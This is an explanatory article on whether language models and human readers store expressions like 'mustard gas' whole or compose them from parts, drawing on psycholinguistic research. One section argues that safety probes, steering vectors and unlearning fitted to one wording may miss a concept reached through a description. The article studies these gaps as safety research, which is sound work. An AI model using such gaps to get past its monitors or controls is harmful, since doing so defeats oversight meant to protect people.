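# Stored wholes and composed parts in how language models represent safety concepts

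## What it means to store an expression whole or build it from its parts

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long asked whether speakers retrieve expressions with several meaningful parts, such as "strawberry", "coffee table" or "kick the bucket", whole from memory or work out their meaning from the parts each time. The same question arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It matters in practice because developers try to detect, suppress or delete what a model knows about dangerous subjects, using tools fitted to particular wordings of those subjects.

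Chemical weapons are a convenient example because a writer can refer to the same substance in at least four ways. "Mustard gas" is an opaque name, since the substance has nothing to do with mustard and is a liquid at room temperature, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mustard Gas*. "Blister agent", the name of its class, is partly transparent: "blister" names the effect, but the reader must take "agent" in a special sense, as in "nerve agent", the name of a different class. "Chemical weapon" is a common phrase that means roughly what its two words suggest. A writer can also avoid these terms with a description such as "the liquid that blistered soldiers' skin in the First World War", which does not name the substance.

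### Storage, composition, frequency and transparency

An expression counts as stored whole when it has its own representation, which a person or model retrieves as a unit and which the representations of its parts do not fully predict. It counts as composed when the person or model works out its meaning from its parts at the time of use. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, where they call composition "computation". In computation, speakers apply general knowledge to produce something new, as when an English speaker who has just learned the invented noun "wug" says "wugs". In storage, they retrieve a finished representation, as they may do with "I don't know" even though they could assemble it.

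Frequency is how often an expression occurs in the language that a person or model has learned from. Houghton and colleagues measure the predictability of phrases such as "pick up" by dividing the number of times "up" follows the verb by the number of times the verb occurs without it, then taking the logarithm. "Divvy up" is rare but predictable, because "divvy" seldom appears without "up".

Semantic transparency is how well the meanings of the parts predict the meaning of the whole. *The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross‐Linguistic Perspective* separates two versions of the idea: how much each part contributes to the whole (how much "snow" and how much "ball" there is in "snowball"), and how well someone could predict the whole from both parts together. The Large Database of English Compounds, *LADEC*, has both kinds of rating for 8,304 compounds. Ratings of each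 part matter because compounds can be opaque in different places: "honeymoon" is opaque in both halves, "bookworm" only in the second, and "raspberry" only in the first. "Mustard gas" is misleading in its first half and, strictly, in its second too. The name makes sense in hindsight, since some forms of the substance are yellowish and reputedly smell of mustard, but a newcomer couldn't predict the meaning from the name.

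Opaque expressions therefore have to be stored whole, while transparent ones can be built from their parts. *Multiple routes for compound word processing in the brain* (MacGregor and Shtyrov, 2013) illustrates this with "homework" and "framework". Anyone who knows "home" and "work" can work out what "homework" means, so the compound doesn't need its own entry in memory. The meaning of "framework" can't be worked out from "frame" and "work", so anyone who understands the word must have stored its meaning. A transparent expression may still have its own entry, most likely because it is used often and retrieving it takes less effort than building it each time.

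Linguists agree that opaque expressions are stored whole. According to *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), they disagree about regular ones. On one view, an expression gets its own representation only if it has properties that its parts cannot explain. On usage-based theories, frequent use is enough. Some proponents of these theories also argue that an expression must have its own representation before it can develop such properties.

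Understanding even a transparent compound takes more than knowing its parts. *Manipulations of word frequency reveal differences* gives the examples "cheesecake", "cupcake" and "wedding cake", in which the first word relates to the cake differently each time, and the reader has to supply the relation. Composition therefore draws on stored knowledge too, though not on an entry for that particular expression. An opaque meaning does have to be stored, but it could take more than one form in memory. A model might hold a unit for "mustard gas", or something closer to a rule that "gas" has a special meaning directly after "mustard". Its answers to questions would look the same either way, which is why researchers examine the model's internals.

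### Three contrasts that are easy to run together

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Virtually all current language models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, a procedure described in *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026). The procedure cuts text into chunks that are roughly words, breaks the chunks into single bytes, and then repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, so "mustard gas" takes at least two tokens however often it occurs. An uncommon single word can also take several tokens. For example, one model splits the bird name "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing".

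The number of tokens in an expression is a poor guide to whether a model stores it whole. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) began allowing merges across word boundaries partway through tokenizer training, and many of the resulting tokens were expressions like "by the way", which work as single units of meaning. But the method chooses merges by frequency alone. Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the same technique with "of the", which is common but is not a unit of meaning.

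Speakers use a fixed expression in a set form and resist changes to it. "By accident" is fixed, while "by the window" is a free phrase because almost any noun could replace "window". A fixed expression can still have a predictable meaning, as "chemical weapon" and "coffee table" do. *The English spaced compound word database* (Riedmann, Juhasz and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 1,162 English compounds written with a space. It leaves open whether readers retrieve such a compound as one entry or retrieve the two words and combine them.

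A name refers to a thing by convention, while a description gives properties that the reader must match to a thing. Composition is enough to understand the phrase "the liquid that blistered soldiers' skin in the First World War", but the reader must also recall that the liquid was mustard gas. When inference is needed, the text may not even include a description. A multi-hop question, for example, is one whose answer requires combining two or more facts. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, one must first work out that the country is France, which the question never mentions.

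Replacing "mustard gas" with a description of it adds tokens, leaves the wording free to vary, and removes the name, all at once. If a safety tool then fails, the experimenter cannot tell from this comparison which change caused the failure.

### Inside a language model

Today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token. The model first looks up each token in a table of learned vectors called embeddings, which are usually several thousand numbers long. A token's embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "gas" has the same embedding in "mustard gas" as in "natural gas".

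The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds an updated vector at every token position, and this is the hidden state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write out the update, which is a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, it is:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds in information from their hidden states in proportion to those weights. Models of this kind cannot attend to later tokens, so the position of "mustard" receives no information from "gas". Any representation of the pair has to form at "gas" or later.

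The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a key-value memory, in which one set of weights responds to patterns in the hidden state and a second set writes the associated content back. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming that information and retrieving facts.

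This design could plausibly support both storage and composition. Attention can bring information about "mustard" to the position of "gas". If an MLP responds to that combination by adding content that neither word carries alone, the model has in effect looked up a stored whole. If the result is only what a general method of combining the two words would produce, the model has composed the phrase. Intermediate cases are possible because every step is an addition, which can be large or small.

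### Probes, steering vectors and unlearning

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to detect some property of the input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares linear probes to thermometers inserted into a network's hidden layers, because they take a reading without changing the model. In the usual safety version, which *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes, the developer runs each prompt through the model, takes the last token's hidden state from the last layer, and trains the classifier on these states to tell malicious prompts from benign ones.

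A steering vector is a direction *v* in the space of hidden states that developers use to change what the model does. They often find it by subtracting the average hidden state on one set of prompts from the average on another. While the model runs, they add a multiple of *v* to the hidden state *h*, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. Developers can also remove the direction by subtracting from *h* its component along *v*. This is a form of ablation, which means disabling something in a model to see what depends on it.

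Both tools rely on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They caution that although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, this does not establish that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it no longer has, or no longer uses, chosen knowledge. The developer supplies a forget set (material to remove) and a retain set (material to keep), then trains the model further until it does badly on the forget set but still does well on the retain set. Methods differ in how they worsen performance on the forget set.

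Each of these tools starts from examples that somebody chose. If every dangerous example contains the words "mustard gas", the developer has fitted the tool to how the model processes those words.

### An argument in four premises

A route is a sequence of internal steps by which an input reaches a concept or a fact. With that term, the worry about safety tools becomes an argument:

1. Models store some multiword expressions whole.
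2. Models can also reach the same concept through the parts of an expression or through a description.
3. The two routes use partly different directions in the hidden states, or partly different weights.
4. A safety tool fitted to one route covers the other poorly.

The conclusion is that a tool can pass its own test and still leave a route open. Each premise is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

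The claim about storage would fail if the parts, together with a general way of combining them, always predicted the representation of the phrase, however common the phrase was. Houghton and colleagues tested a version of this by training a probe to recognise "up" as an ordinary preposition and then applying it to "up" in thousands of verb phrases. They argue that if the phrases were purely compositional, "up" would look the same in all of them. That is too strict for a transformer, where attention alters every word in every context, but comparing common and rare phrases is still informative because the token and the construction are the same in both. In OLMo-3 7B, an openly available model, the probe's score fell as phrases became more frequent, and fell further as they became more predictable. But "up" was still recognisable in phrases that were fairly frequent and predictable. They estimate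 that the probe would give a probability of about 99 percent for a phrase one standard deviation above average in both frequency and predictability.

Premise 2 would fail if a model could answer questions about a thing by name but did no better than chance when a description replaced the name. If the name is opaque, its parts don't help identify the thing, so the model has to rely on the description alone. The test needs new descriptions because a familiar one, such as "the Big Apple" for New York, may itself be stored whole, and success with it would not show whether the model can build meaning from parts.

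The decisive test of whether a model handles names and descriptions by separate routes is to disable one route and see whether the other still works. If every ablation that damaged the handling of names damaged descriptions equally, there would be no reason to propose two routes. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this type on copying. It identifies some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that copy text token by token, and others that copy whole words by meaning. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the first group ruined the copying of nonsense strings but left translation working. Disabling the second group damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either operation, since both routes can copy them. Results were less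 clear for Pythia-6.9b, one of the three other models tested. This is good evidence that a model can have two independent ways of doing one job, but the job was copying harmless vocabulary, and extending the result to recognising a weapon under two descriptions is an extrapolation.

The word "partly" in premise 3 also matters, because routes can overlap. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton and colleagues split the representation of a word such as "walk" into what all its uses share, what it shares with other verbs, and a remainder specific to "walk" as a verb. In the deepest layers of six models, between 11 and 24 percent of that remainder lay along directions that the two general components also occupied, several times more than expected by chance. If phrases behave like single words here, a tool that acts along the general directions would catch some of what is specific to a stored expression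 but miss most of it. Routes might also start apart and meet in a later layer, in which case a probe could cover both only if it came after the point where they meet.

Premise 4 is the easiest to test, because a tool can be fitted on names alone and then tried on descriptions. Equal performance on both would refute the premise, even if the model processes them by different internal routes. The evidence so far is mixed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports on probes that use hidden states to predict which capabilities a query calls for. The probes for the model Llama 3.1 8B were right 94 percent of the time on the main test set, but only 60 percent on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. A classifier that used only word counts fell further, from 83 percent to 39, so the probes had picked up something beyond vocabulary. However, misleading wording is a different change from replacing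 a name with a description, and these probes were not designed to detect hazards.

The conclusion depends more on some of the four premises than on others. A second route to the concept (premise 2) and poor coverage of that route (premise 4) are enough to leave a gap. The premises about storage and separate directions explain why coverage would be poor. If they were false, a tool could still be narrow for more ordinary reasons, such as a classifier relying on a few words in its training examples. "Pass its own test" also assumes that the developers drew the test from the same kind of wording as the training examples. A test that mixed names, free phrases and fresh descriptions would reveal the gap in the tool's score.

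## How people recognise compound words

Readers recognise a familiar compound such as "strawberry" in well under a second, and they can't tell by introspection whether they looked it up whole or assembled it from its parts. Psycholinguists therefore rely on small differences in response time, often only tens of milliseconds. Their usual task is lexical decision, in which participants see a string of letters and press one button if it is a word and another if it is an invented nonword.

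Researchers first developed much of the theory for prefixes and endings, and later extended it to compounds. A morpheme is the smallest unit of language that carries meaning, so "strawberry" contains the morphemes "straw" and "berry". The words that make up a compound are called its constituents.

### Three accounts of how readers find a word

Taft and Forster (1975), in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*, argued that readers split a prefixed word into morphemes before they find it in memory. People took longer to decide that "juvenate", the stem of "rejuvenate", is not a word than to decide the same about "pertoire", which is "repertoire" without its first two letters. The difference makes sense if memory has an entry for "juvenate", which the reader finds and then has to reject, but none for "pertoire", because the "re" in "repertoire" is not a prefix.

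The following year Taft and Forster tested nonwords that looked like compounds. People were slower to reject "dustworth" and "footmilge", which begin with a real word, than "trowbreak" and "mowdflisk", which do not. A real word in second position made little difference. Taft and Forster concluded that readers use the first constituent to find the compound in memory, so "straw" leads them to the entry for "strawberry". On this account "strawberry" is still stored whole, and readers take it apart only to find its entry.

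In 1983, Butterworth proposed the rival theory of full listing, in which every word a person knows has its own entry in memory, even a regular form such as "walked". Laudanna, Cermele and Caramazza (1997) explain in *Morpho-lexical Representations in Naming* that, in such theories, memory groups these entries into families of related words, so "straw" can influence the recognition of "strawberry" even if the reader never splits the compound.

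A third group of theories has both processes running at once. In *Lexical access and inflectional morphology*, Caramazza, Laudanna and Romani (1988) interpret their results with a model in which a string of letters activates units for whole words and morphemes in parallel. Whichever reaches its threshold first opens the word's entry. For a known word, this is normally the whole-word unit, because it doesn't have to wait for the reader to split the string, though a rare word with a common stem may be an exception. The entry keeps the stem and the ending separate. Schreuder and Baayen (1995) developed another parallel-route theory.

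These theories answer two separate questions, one about how the reader reaches an entry and one about what the entry contains.

| Theory | How the reader reaches the entry | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition first (Taft and Forster) | Through a stem or first constituent | The whole word, filed under that part |
| Full listing (Butterworth) | Through the whole word | The whole word, linked to its relatives |
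| Parallel routes (Caramazza and colleagues) | Through the whole word or its morphemes, whichever is faster | A stem and an ending, kept apart |

### The frequency test

People recognise common words faster than rare ones, so researchers can test the theories by measuring how quickly people read compounds. Reading speed should depend on how often readers have met the compound if they retrieve it as a unit, and on how common its parts are if they go through the parts. Experimenters separate the two effects by comparing compounds that differ in frequency but have equally common parts, and equally common compounds whose parts differ in frequency. "Mustard gas" would be a useful item because it is a rare compound made of two common words.

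Both frequencies usually matter. In *Morphological Structures and Lexical Access*, Burani, Salmaso and Caramazza tested Italian verb forms such as "sentito" ("heard"), whose root is "sent-". The frequencies of the root and of the specific form each affected how long people took to decide.

Neither an effect of root frequency nor an effect of whole-word frequency is conclusive on its own. Supporters of full listing can attribute the first to links within a word family. Supporters of decomposition can attribute the second to practice at combining the parts, such as "straw" and "berry", rather than to retrieval of the whole word. The frequency test is better at ruling out simple theories, in which only one of the two frequencies should matter, than at identifying the mechanism.

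### A race between two routes

Parallel-route theories often treat recognition as a race between retrieving a compound whole and composing it from its parts. Suppose each route is equally likely to take 500 or 600 milliseconds, and the two times are independent. Each route alone then averages 550 milliseconds. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one route finishes in 500 milliseconds, so the faster route averages (500 + 500 + 500 + 600) / 4 = 525 milliseconds. Recognition is 25 milliseconds faster on average than with either route alone, even though neither route speeds up the other.

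A race also makes the effect of one frequency depend on the other. Suppose that the whole-word route takes 500 or 600 milliseconds for a common compound and 600 or 700 for a rare one. The route through the parts always takes 700 milliseconds if the constituents are rare, and 500 or 600 if they are common. The average winning times are then:

| | Rare constituents | Common constituents |
|---|---|---|
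| Common compound | 550 ms | 525 ms |
| Rare compound | 650 ms | 550 ms |
| Effect of compound frequency | 100 ms | 25 ms |

A compound's frequency matters much less when its constituents are common, because the route through the parts is more often the faster one. The two routes remain independent.

Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997), in *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch*, fitted a race model to decision times for plurals ending in "-en". These plurals are regular, so a reader could always work them out, but the experiments gave evidence that people store the frequent ones. The model reproduced the pattern with essentially one adjustable number, the speed of the route that splits the word. Splitting seemed slow, and the researchers attributed this to the ending, which in Dutch appears mostly on verbs, so that a reader who strips "-en" from a noun must first overcome the expectation of a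 verb. Consistent with this explanation, the frequency of the particular form affected decision times for nouns but not for verbs.

The Dutch result is hard to explain if people store only irregular or opaque forms, because these plurals are neither. It also suggests that people store a form when working it out takes a lot of effort, as well as when they meet it often. In *The Balance of Storage and Computation in Morphological Processing*, Bertram, Schreuder and Baayen (2000) examined when people store forms and when they work them out, across several Dutch and Finnish endings. They considered whether the ending has a second function, how freely speakers use it to make new words, and whether it creates a new word or only a grammatical form of an existing one.

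### Nonwords and priming

Nonwords let researchers study decomposition without interference from a stored entry for the whole. Caramazza and colleagues used Italian strings such as "dormevo", which joins the stem of "dormire" ("to sleep") to an ending from a different class of verbs. People found these strings hardest to reject as words. Strings with only a real stem or only a real ending were easier, and strings with neither, like "decrelo", were easiest.

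Critics objected that lexical decision encourages special strategies. Rubin, Becker and Freeman found in 1979 that words with a false prefix, like "relish", took longer than truly prefixed words only when every nonword in the experiment had a prefix. Readers may have begun stripping prefixes because it helped with that particular list of items.

Laudanna and colleagues responded by asking 21 Italian speakers to read the strings aloud, which does not require deciding whether a string is a word. If readers find familiar morphemes in "dormevo", those morphemes should now help, because their pronunciation is ready to use. People began reading strings like "dormevo" after 582 milliseconds on average, compared with 607 for strings like "decrelo". The experiment had only 20 strings of each type, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold on the strictest statistical test, which generalises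 over people and strings together. The reversal is still persuasive, because a strategy for rejecting nonwords would not explain why the same structure speeds up reading aloud.

Nonwords can show only that people are able to decompose, because a nonword has no stored whole to retrieve. To study real compounds, researchers used priming, in which one word appears before another and may speed up the response to it. "Doctor", for example, makes "nurse" easier to recognise. In 1990, Sandra used priming in Dutch to test whether readers activate the meanings of a compound's constituents. An English version of the test would show "bread" before "butterfly". If people always broke up the compound and understood "butter", seeing "bread" first should help them recognise "butterfly". Sandra found no priming for opaque compounds like "butterfly", but did find it for transparent ones like "birthday", which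 would follow "death" in an English version.

Zwitserlood reversed the order in 1994 by showing Dutch compounds first. Both transparent and opaque compounds sped up recognition of their constituents. When the word that followed was related to a constituent only in meaning, transparent and partly opaque compounds helped, but fully opaque ones did not. In 2003, Libben and colleagues found a compatible result in English using four types of compound, with each half either transparent or opaque ("carwash", "strawberry", "jailbird" and "hogwash"). Seeing a constituent first helped with all four types, although people were slower overall when the second half was opaque.

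Readers detect the words inside a compound even when those words are misleading, but whether the meanings of those words play a part depends on the compound's transparency. Detection may not require a real compound. *Taking the book from the bookshelf* (2018) found that briefly flashing "pimebook" made "book" easier to recognise, while flashing "pibookme" did not, so a known word at the edge of a string seems to be enough. Priming from "hogwash" to "wash" is therefore weak evidence that readers build the meaning of "hogwash" from "wash".

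Using a compound's parts can slow recognition. In one series of English experiments, people recognised opaque compounds, whose parts don't reveal their meaning (such as "hogwash"), faster than words of a single morpheme. This advantage disappeared when the researchers encouraged readers to split the compounds, and common constituents then sometimes slowed readers down. This is probably because readers think of the meanings of "hog" and "wash", which conflict with "nonsense".

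### Eye movements on short and long compounds

Eye-tracking can show whether readers process a compound's parts or the whole word first, because they pause on a long word several times and researchers can time each pause, or fixation. A button press can't show this order because it comes at the end of recognition. In a 2003 eye-tracking study of Finnish, Bertram and Hyönä found that the frequency of the first constituent affected the earliest fixations on long compounds, while the frequency of the whole compound mattered more for short ones. They attributed the difference to visual acuity: a reader can take in a short compound at a glance, but in a long one the first constituent is clearly visible before the rest, so processing through the parts starts earlier.

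*Reading Polymorphemic Dutch Compounds* (Kuperman, Schreuder and colleagues, 2009) reports a much larger test. Nineteen Dutch students judged whether strings of letters were real words while a camera tracked their eyes. The strings were 1,250 real compounds and 1,250 invented ones, all 8 to 12 letters long and most of them 12. The theories predicted that frequency effects would appear in different orders. If readers recognise the whole first and its parts afterwards, the frequency of the compound should matter before the frequency of either constituent. If they assemble the compound from left to right, the frequency of the left constituent should matter first, then that of the right, and that of the whole compound no earlier than that of the right. Taft and Forster's 1976 theory also implied that the frequency of the right constituent should never matter.

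None of these sequences appeared. Compound frequency and left-constituent frequency affected the first fixation, and right-constituent frequency had an effect only later. Most first fixations fell on the left constituent. Only 18 percent of the strings needed a single fixation, and compound frequency still affected the first fixation when the researchers excluded those cases. Readers were evidently using knowledge of the whole compound before they had looked directly at all of it, perhaps by matching its opening letters and length against words they knew.

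The early effect of compound frequency is good evidence against theories in which readers recognise all the parts before the whole. It is harder to explain as practice in combining the constituents, because the frequency of the right constituent had no effect at that stage. Kuperman and colleagues still allow that compound frequency may partly reflect memories of having combined the same parts before. The result is more striking because half the strings were invented compounds, which should have encouraged readers to break the strings into parts. Participants read single words on a screen, which is not normal reading, but a parallel study of Finnish compounds in sentences gave very similar results.

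Compound frequency had its largest effect on both first fixations and decision times when the left constituent was rare. Kuperman and colleagues take this as evidence that the routes interact. The pattern alone doesn't establish that, because the race between independent routes in the table above also produces it. They also cite a stronger argument for interaction from 2003 simulations by Pollatsek, Reichle and Rayner, in which two parallel routes could not match eye-movement data unless they influenced each other.

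The frequency of the right constituent mattered more when the left constituent allowed many continuations, because the right one was then harder to predict. "Shoe", for example, begins many compounds, including "shoelace" and "shoe shop", so a reader who has seen only "shoe" cannot be sure what follows.

These experiments bear only indirectly on names such as "nerve agent". They used ordinary vocabulary, and most of the compounds were written without a space, whereas the space in "nerve agent" shows the reader where the first word ends. They also measured how quickly people recognise a word. A person could recognise "mustard gas" by either route and then draw on the same knowledge about it, so two routes to a word don't imply two stores of facts.

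### Working out a meaning by analogy

After recognising the parts of a compound, a reader must still work out how they combine. *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy* (Shen and Baayen, 2026) compares two ways of doing this, using vectors that represent the meanings of Mandarin words. The older method, CAOSS, learns a single transformation for all compounds. It multiplies the first constituent's vector by one table of learned weights and the second's by another, then adds the results.

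Their own method, the Compound Analogy Model or CAM, uses only the compounds that share a constituent with the one in question. In English terms, it would estimate what "berry" contributes by taking the vector for "strawberry" and subtracting "straw", taking "blueberry" and subtracting "blue", and so on, then averaging the differences. It does the same for the first constituent. If *a* and *b* are the vectors of the two constituents and *s*(*a*) and *s*(*b*) are these average shifts, the predicted meaning is:

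½ × [(*a* + *s*(*a*)) + (*b* + *s*(*b*))]

A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the right compound's vector than to any other compound's. On compounds withheld from training, CAM was right 17 percent of the time and CAOSS 16 percent. The gap was much wider on compounds used in training. When the researchers withheld the rarest tenth of compounds, CAM got 45 percent of the rest right and CAOSS 19 percent.

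CAM's score on familiar compounds overstates its ability to compose, because each compound contributes to the averages that predict it. In the extreme case, neither constituent occurs in any other compound. If *w* is the compound's own vector, then *s*(*a*) = *w* − *b* and *s*(*b*) = *w* − *a*, so the formula returns exactly *w*, which amounts to retrieving a stored whole. With that compound withheld, the prediction is only the average of its two constituents. Scores on withheld compounds are therefore the fairer measure of composition, and on these, analogy has only a slight advantage.

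Shen and Baayen conclude that obligatory decomposition cannot explain how people understand two-character Mandarin compounds, because no general calculation recovers enough of their meanings from the parts. This is a strong objection to theories in which readers compute the meaning, but a weaker one to Taft and Forster's theory, in which readers use the first constituent only to find an entry that already contains the meaning.

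Shen and Baayen also used measures from the two models to predict how quickly people recognised 8,752 two-character compounds. CAM's measures fitted the decision times somewhat better than the other model's. Adding a measure from a network that maps a compound's written characters directly to its meaning improved the fit considerably more. They therefore think that analogy supports the directly retrieved meaning when a compound is familiar, and provides the rough meaning when it is new.

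### One learning mechanism or two

Storage and composition might also be two patterns of behaviour produced by one process. Rumelhart and McClelland made this case in 1986 with a network that learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses. It had no rule for adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions, and the same connections produced both "walked" and "sang". *Storage or decomposition in Dutch morphological processing* (2018) explains that models of this type represent every word as a pattern over interconnected units, however many morphemes it has.

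Baayen and colleagues extended the argument to reading in 2011. Their network linked letters and letter pairs directly to meanings, with no entries for compounds or stems, yet it reproduced effects of both whole-word and constituent frequency. In "hogwash", for example, the letter pair "gw" is rare in English, so each encounter with the word strengthens the link from "gw" to the meaning "nonsense". Such links become stronger for common compounds, which produces a whole-word effect. The network also learns about the letters of "wash" from every other word that contains them, which produces a constituent effect. Because a single network can produce both effects, the frequency test cannot establish that people have two routes.

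A later model of the same family handles grammatical endings well. Baayen, Berg and Mohamed (2025), in *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity*, describe a test on Finnish nouns, which have 14 cases and many irregular stems. The model received four-letter sequences and no information about stems or endings. It identified the meanings of 64 percent of nearly 14,600 forms that were not in its training data. It had also learned something very like endings. For most combinations of case and number, the letter sequences at the ends of words had acquired vectors close to the average meaning of that combination.

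Compounds are harder for the network. A new compound may contain a letter pair at its boundary that the network has never seen, and the relation between constituents varies from one compound to another. Baayen and colleagues argue that compounding lacks the restrictions that make generalisation possible for endings. This limits what a direct mapping from letters to meanings can explain, and is one reason Shen and Baayen pair such a mapping with analogy.

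Other researchers defend two mechanisms. In *Morphological structure and the processing of inflected words*, Clahsen, Eisenbeiss and Sonnenstuhl-Henning (1997) hold that people keep irregular forms in an associative memory but typically compute regular ones from a stem and an ending. Pinker and Ullman (2002) defended a similar position. They conceded that memory for irregular verbs works somewhat like a network, since people invent past tenses such as "splung" for "spling" by analogy with "sling" and "slung". They also conceded that people may store some regular forms, so the Dutch plurals do not refute their position. But they argued that a rule is needed to explain why people add "-ed" to new verbs that resemble no verb they know.

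Their other main evidence came from patients. Some people with damage to the brain's memory systems have more trouble with irregular past tenses, while some with damage to the systems for grammar and movement have more trouble with regular ones. One would expect this pattern if the two kinds of verb used different mechanisms. Supporters of a single mechanism reply that a network can learn every verb in the same way and still show this pattern when damaged, if irregular verbs depend more on its units for meaning and regular verbs more on its units for sound. A language model could likewise develop separate routes for stored and composed expressions even though one training procedure sets all its weights.

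## How people understand idioms and frequent phrases

The idiom "kick the bucket" is as opaque as "hogwash", since nothing about kicking or buckets suggests dying. Unlike "hogwash", it is also an ordinary phrase that could describe someone kicking a pail. A listener therefore has to notice that the words form an idiom as well as find its meaning in memory, and people do this constantly. *Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases* (Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen, 2006) cites an estimate by the linguist Ray Jackendoff that speakers know roughly as many fixed expressions as single words, if names, titles and poems count. Since an adult recognises about 60,000 words, storing those expressions could double a person's mental dictionary.

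### Four accounts of how people find an idiom's meaning

In 1973, Bobrow and Bell proposed that people keep idioms in a list separate from ordinary vocabulary and consult it in a special mode of processing. Participants read a series of idioms or a series of literal sentences, then a sentence that could be taken either way, and reported which meaning they noticed first. Those who had just read idioms were more likely to notice the idiomatic meaning first. This is weak evidence for a separate list, because reading several idioms could lead anyone to expect another, and because the method relied on participants' own reports.

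Swinney and Cutler (1979), in *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, proposed that people store idioms as long words alongside ordinary words, not in a separate list. They timed people deciding whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. People accepted idioms faster than matched control phrases, as if they could look up "break the ice" but had to put "break the cup" together from its words. This advantage held across different categories of idiom, regardless of how strongly each word predicted the next or whether participants had noticed idioms in the experiment.

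Many experiments have since found the same advantage, which *Is all formulaic language created equal* (Carrol and Conklin, 2020) calls the idiom superiority effect. Idioms have unpredictable meanings, but people have also met them many times as complete strings, and either difference from the control phrases could explain the advantage. Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf (2009) separated the two by adding clichés, which are familiar but mean what they seem to mean. People judged both clichés and idioms faster than control phrases, by about the same amount. The advantage therefore seems to come from familiarity with the string, so familiar phrases with predictable meanings should have it too.

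People may recognize an idiom quickly and still work out its literal meaning along the way. According to a 1970s theory of indirect requests such as "Can you pass the salt?", listeners always start with the literal meaning and look for another only if it doesn't fit the context. Gibbs (1980), in *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation*, argued that people go directly to the figurative meaning of an idiom. In his experiment, students read short stories that ended in a sentence such as "He's singing a different tune", which described President Carter changing his mind on the military budget in one story and a singer performing a different song in another. The students then judged whether a paraphrase was correct, taking 1,808 milliseconds on average after the idiomatic use and 2,504 after the literal one.

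If people always worked out the literal meaning first, they should have understood the literal uses faster. Students also took the figurative meaning by default. When they saw the sentences without a story, they got 51 percent of responses to the literal paraphrase wrong, compared with 15 percent for the idiomatic one. Gibbs suggested that readers of a literal use think of the idiomatic meaning first and then have to correct themselves. Consistent with this, students tested a day after hearing the stories recalled 61 percent of the literal uses and 43 percent of the idiomatic ones, perhaps because the literal uses had taken more thought.

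The paraphrase test came after the sentence had ended, however, so it couldn't detect literal meanings that were only briefly active. In *The comprehension of idioms*, Cacciari and Tabossi (1988) measured activation much sooner after people heard the words. People listened to a sentence that ended in an idiom, then decided whether a string of letters on a screen was a word. Some of the words were related to the idiom's figurative meaning and others to the literal meaning of its last word. An English version might use "on cloud nine", with "happy" as the figurative word and "ten" as the literal one.

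The result depended on how early listeners could recognise the idiom. When they could predict it before its last word, as with "on cloud nine" after "on cloud", they responded faster to the figurative word. When nothing identified the idiom until it was complete, they responded faster to the literal word, and the figurative meaning became active only about 300 milliseconds later. Cacciari and Tabossi concluded that listeners process an idiom word by word, like any other phrase, until they have heard enough to recognise the configuration. They called the information that allows this recognition the idiom's key.

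Sprenger and colleagues object that the theory provides no reliable way to identify the key of any given idiom. They suggest replacing the key with a threshold. In their version, each word adds some activation to the idiom, distinctive words add more, and the listener recognises the idiom once the total is high enough. This also explains why context helps, since a story about somebody's good mood would start "on cloud nine" closer to its threshold.

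### Why an idiom is not a long word

Speakers know that "kick the bucket" contains a verb, since they say "kicked the bucket" and not "kick the bucketed". Many idioms also have parts with their own meanings. Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, distinguish idiomatic phrases such as "kick the bucket" and "saw logs", whose meaning belongs only to the whole, from idiomatically combining expressions such as "pull strings" and "take advantage". In "pull strings", "strings" corresponds roughly to personal connections and "pull" to making use of them, so a speaker can modify one part, as in "pulled a few political strings". These meanings are still conventional, since a newcomer to English couldn't predict them, but they are divided among the words.

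Gibbs and Nayak built a psychological theory on this distinction in 1989. They proposed that people use the parts of decomposable idioms, the ones with meaningful parts, to understand them, and that this makes these idioms more flexible. The evidence for this theory is weaker than the linguistic examples suggest. In *Processing Idiomatic Expressions* (Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf, 2008), speakers agreed about which idioms were decomposable in only a small number of cases. *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing* (Libben and Titone, 2008) concludes that decomposability plays a limited role in the earliest stages of comprehension. Showing that an idiom's parts carry some of its meaning therefore doesn't show that people use those parts when they process it.

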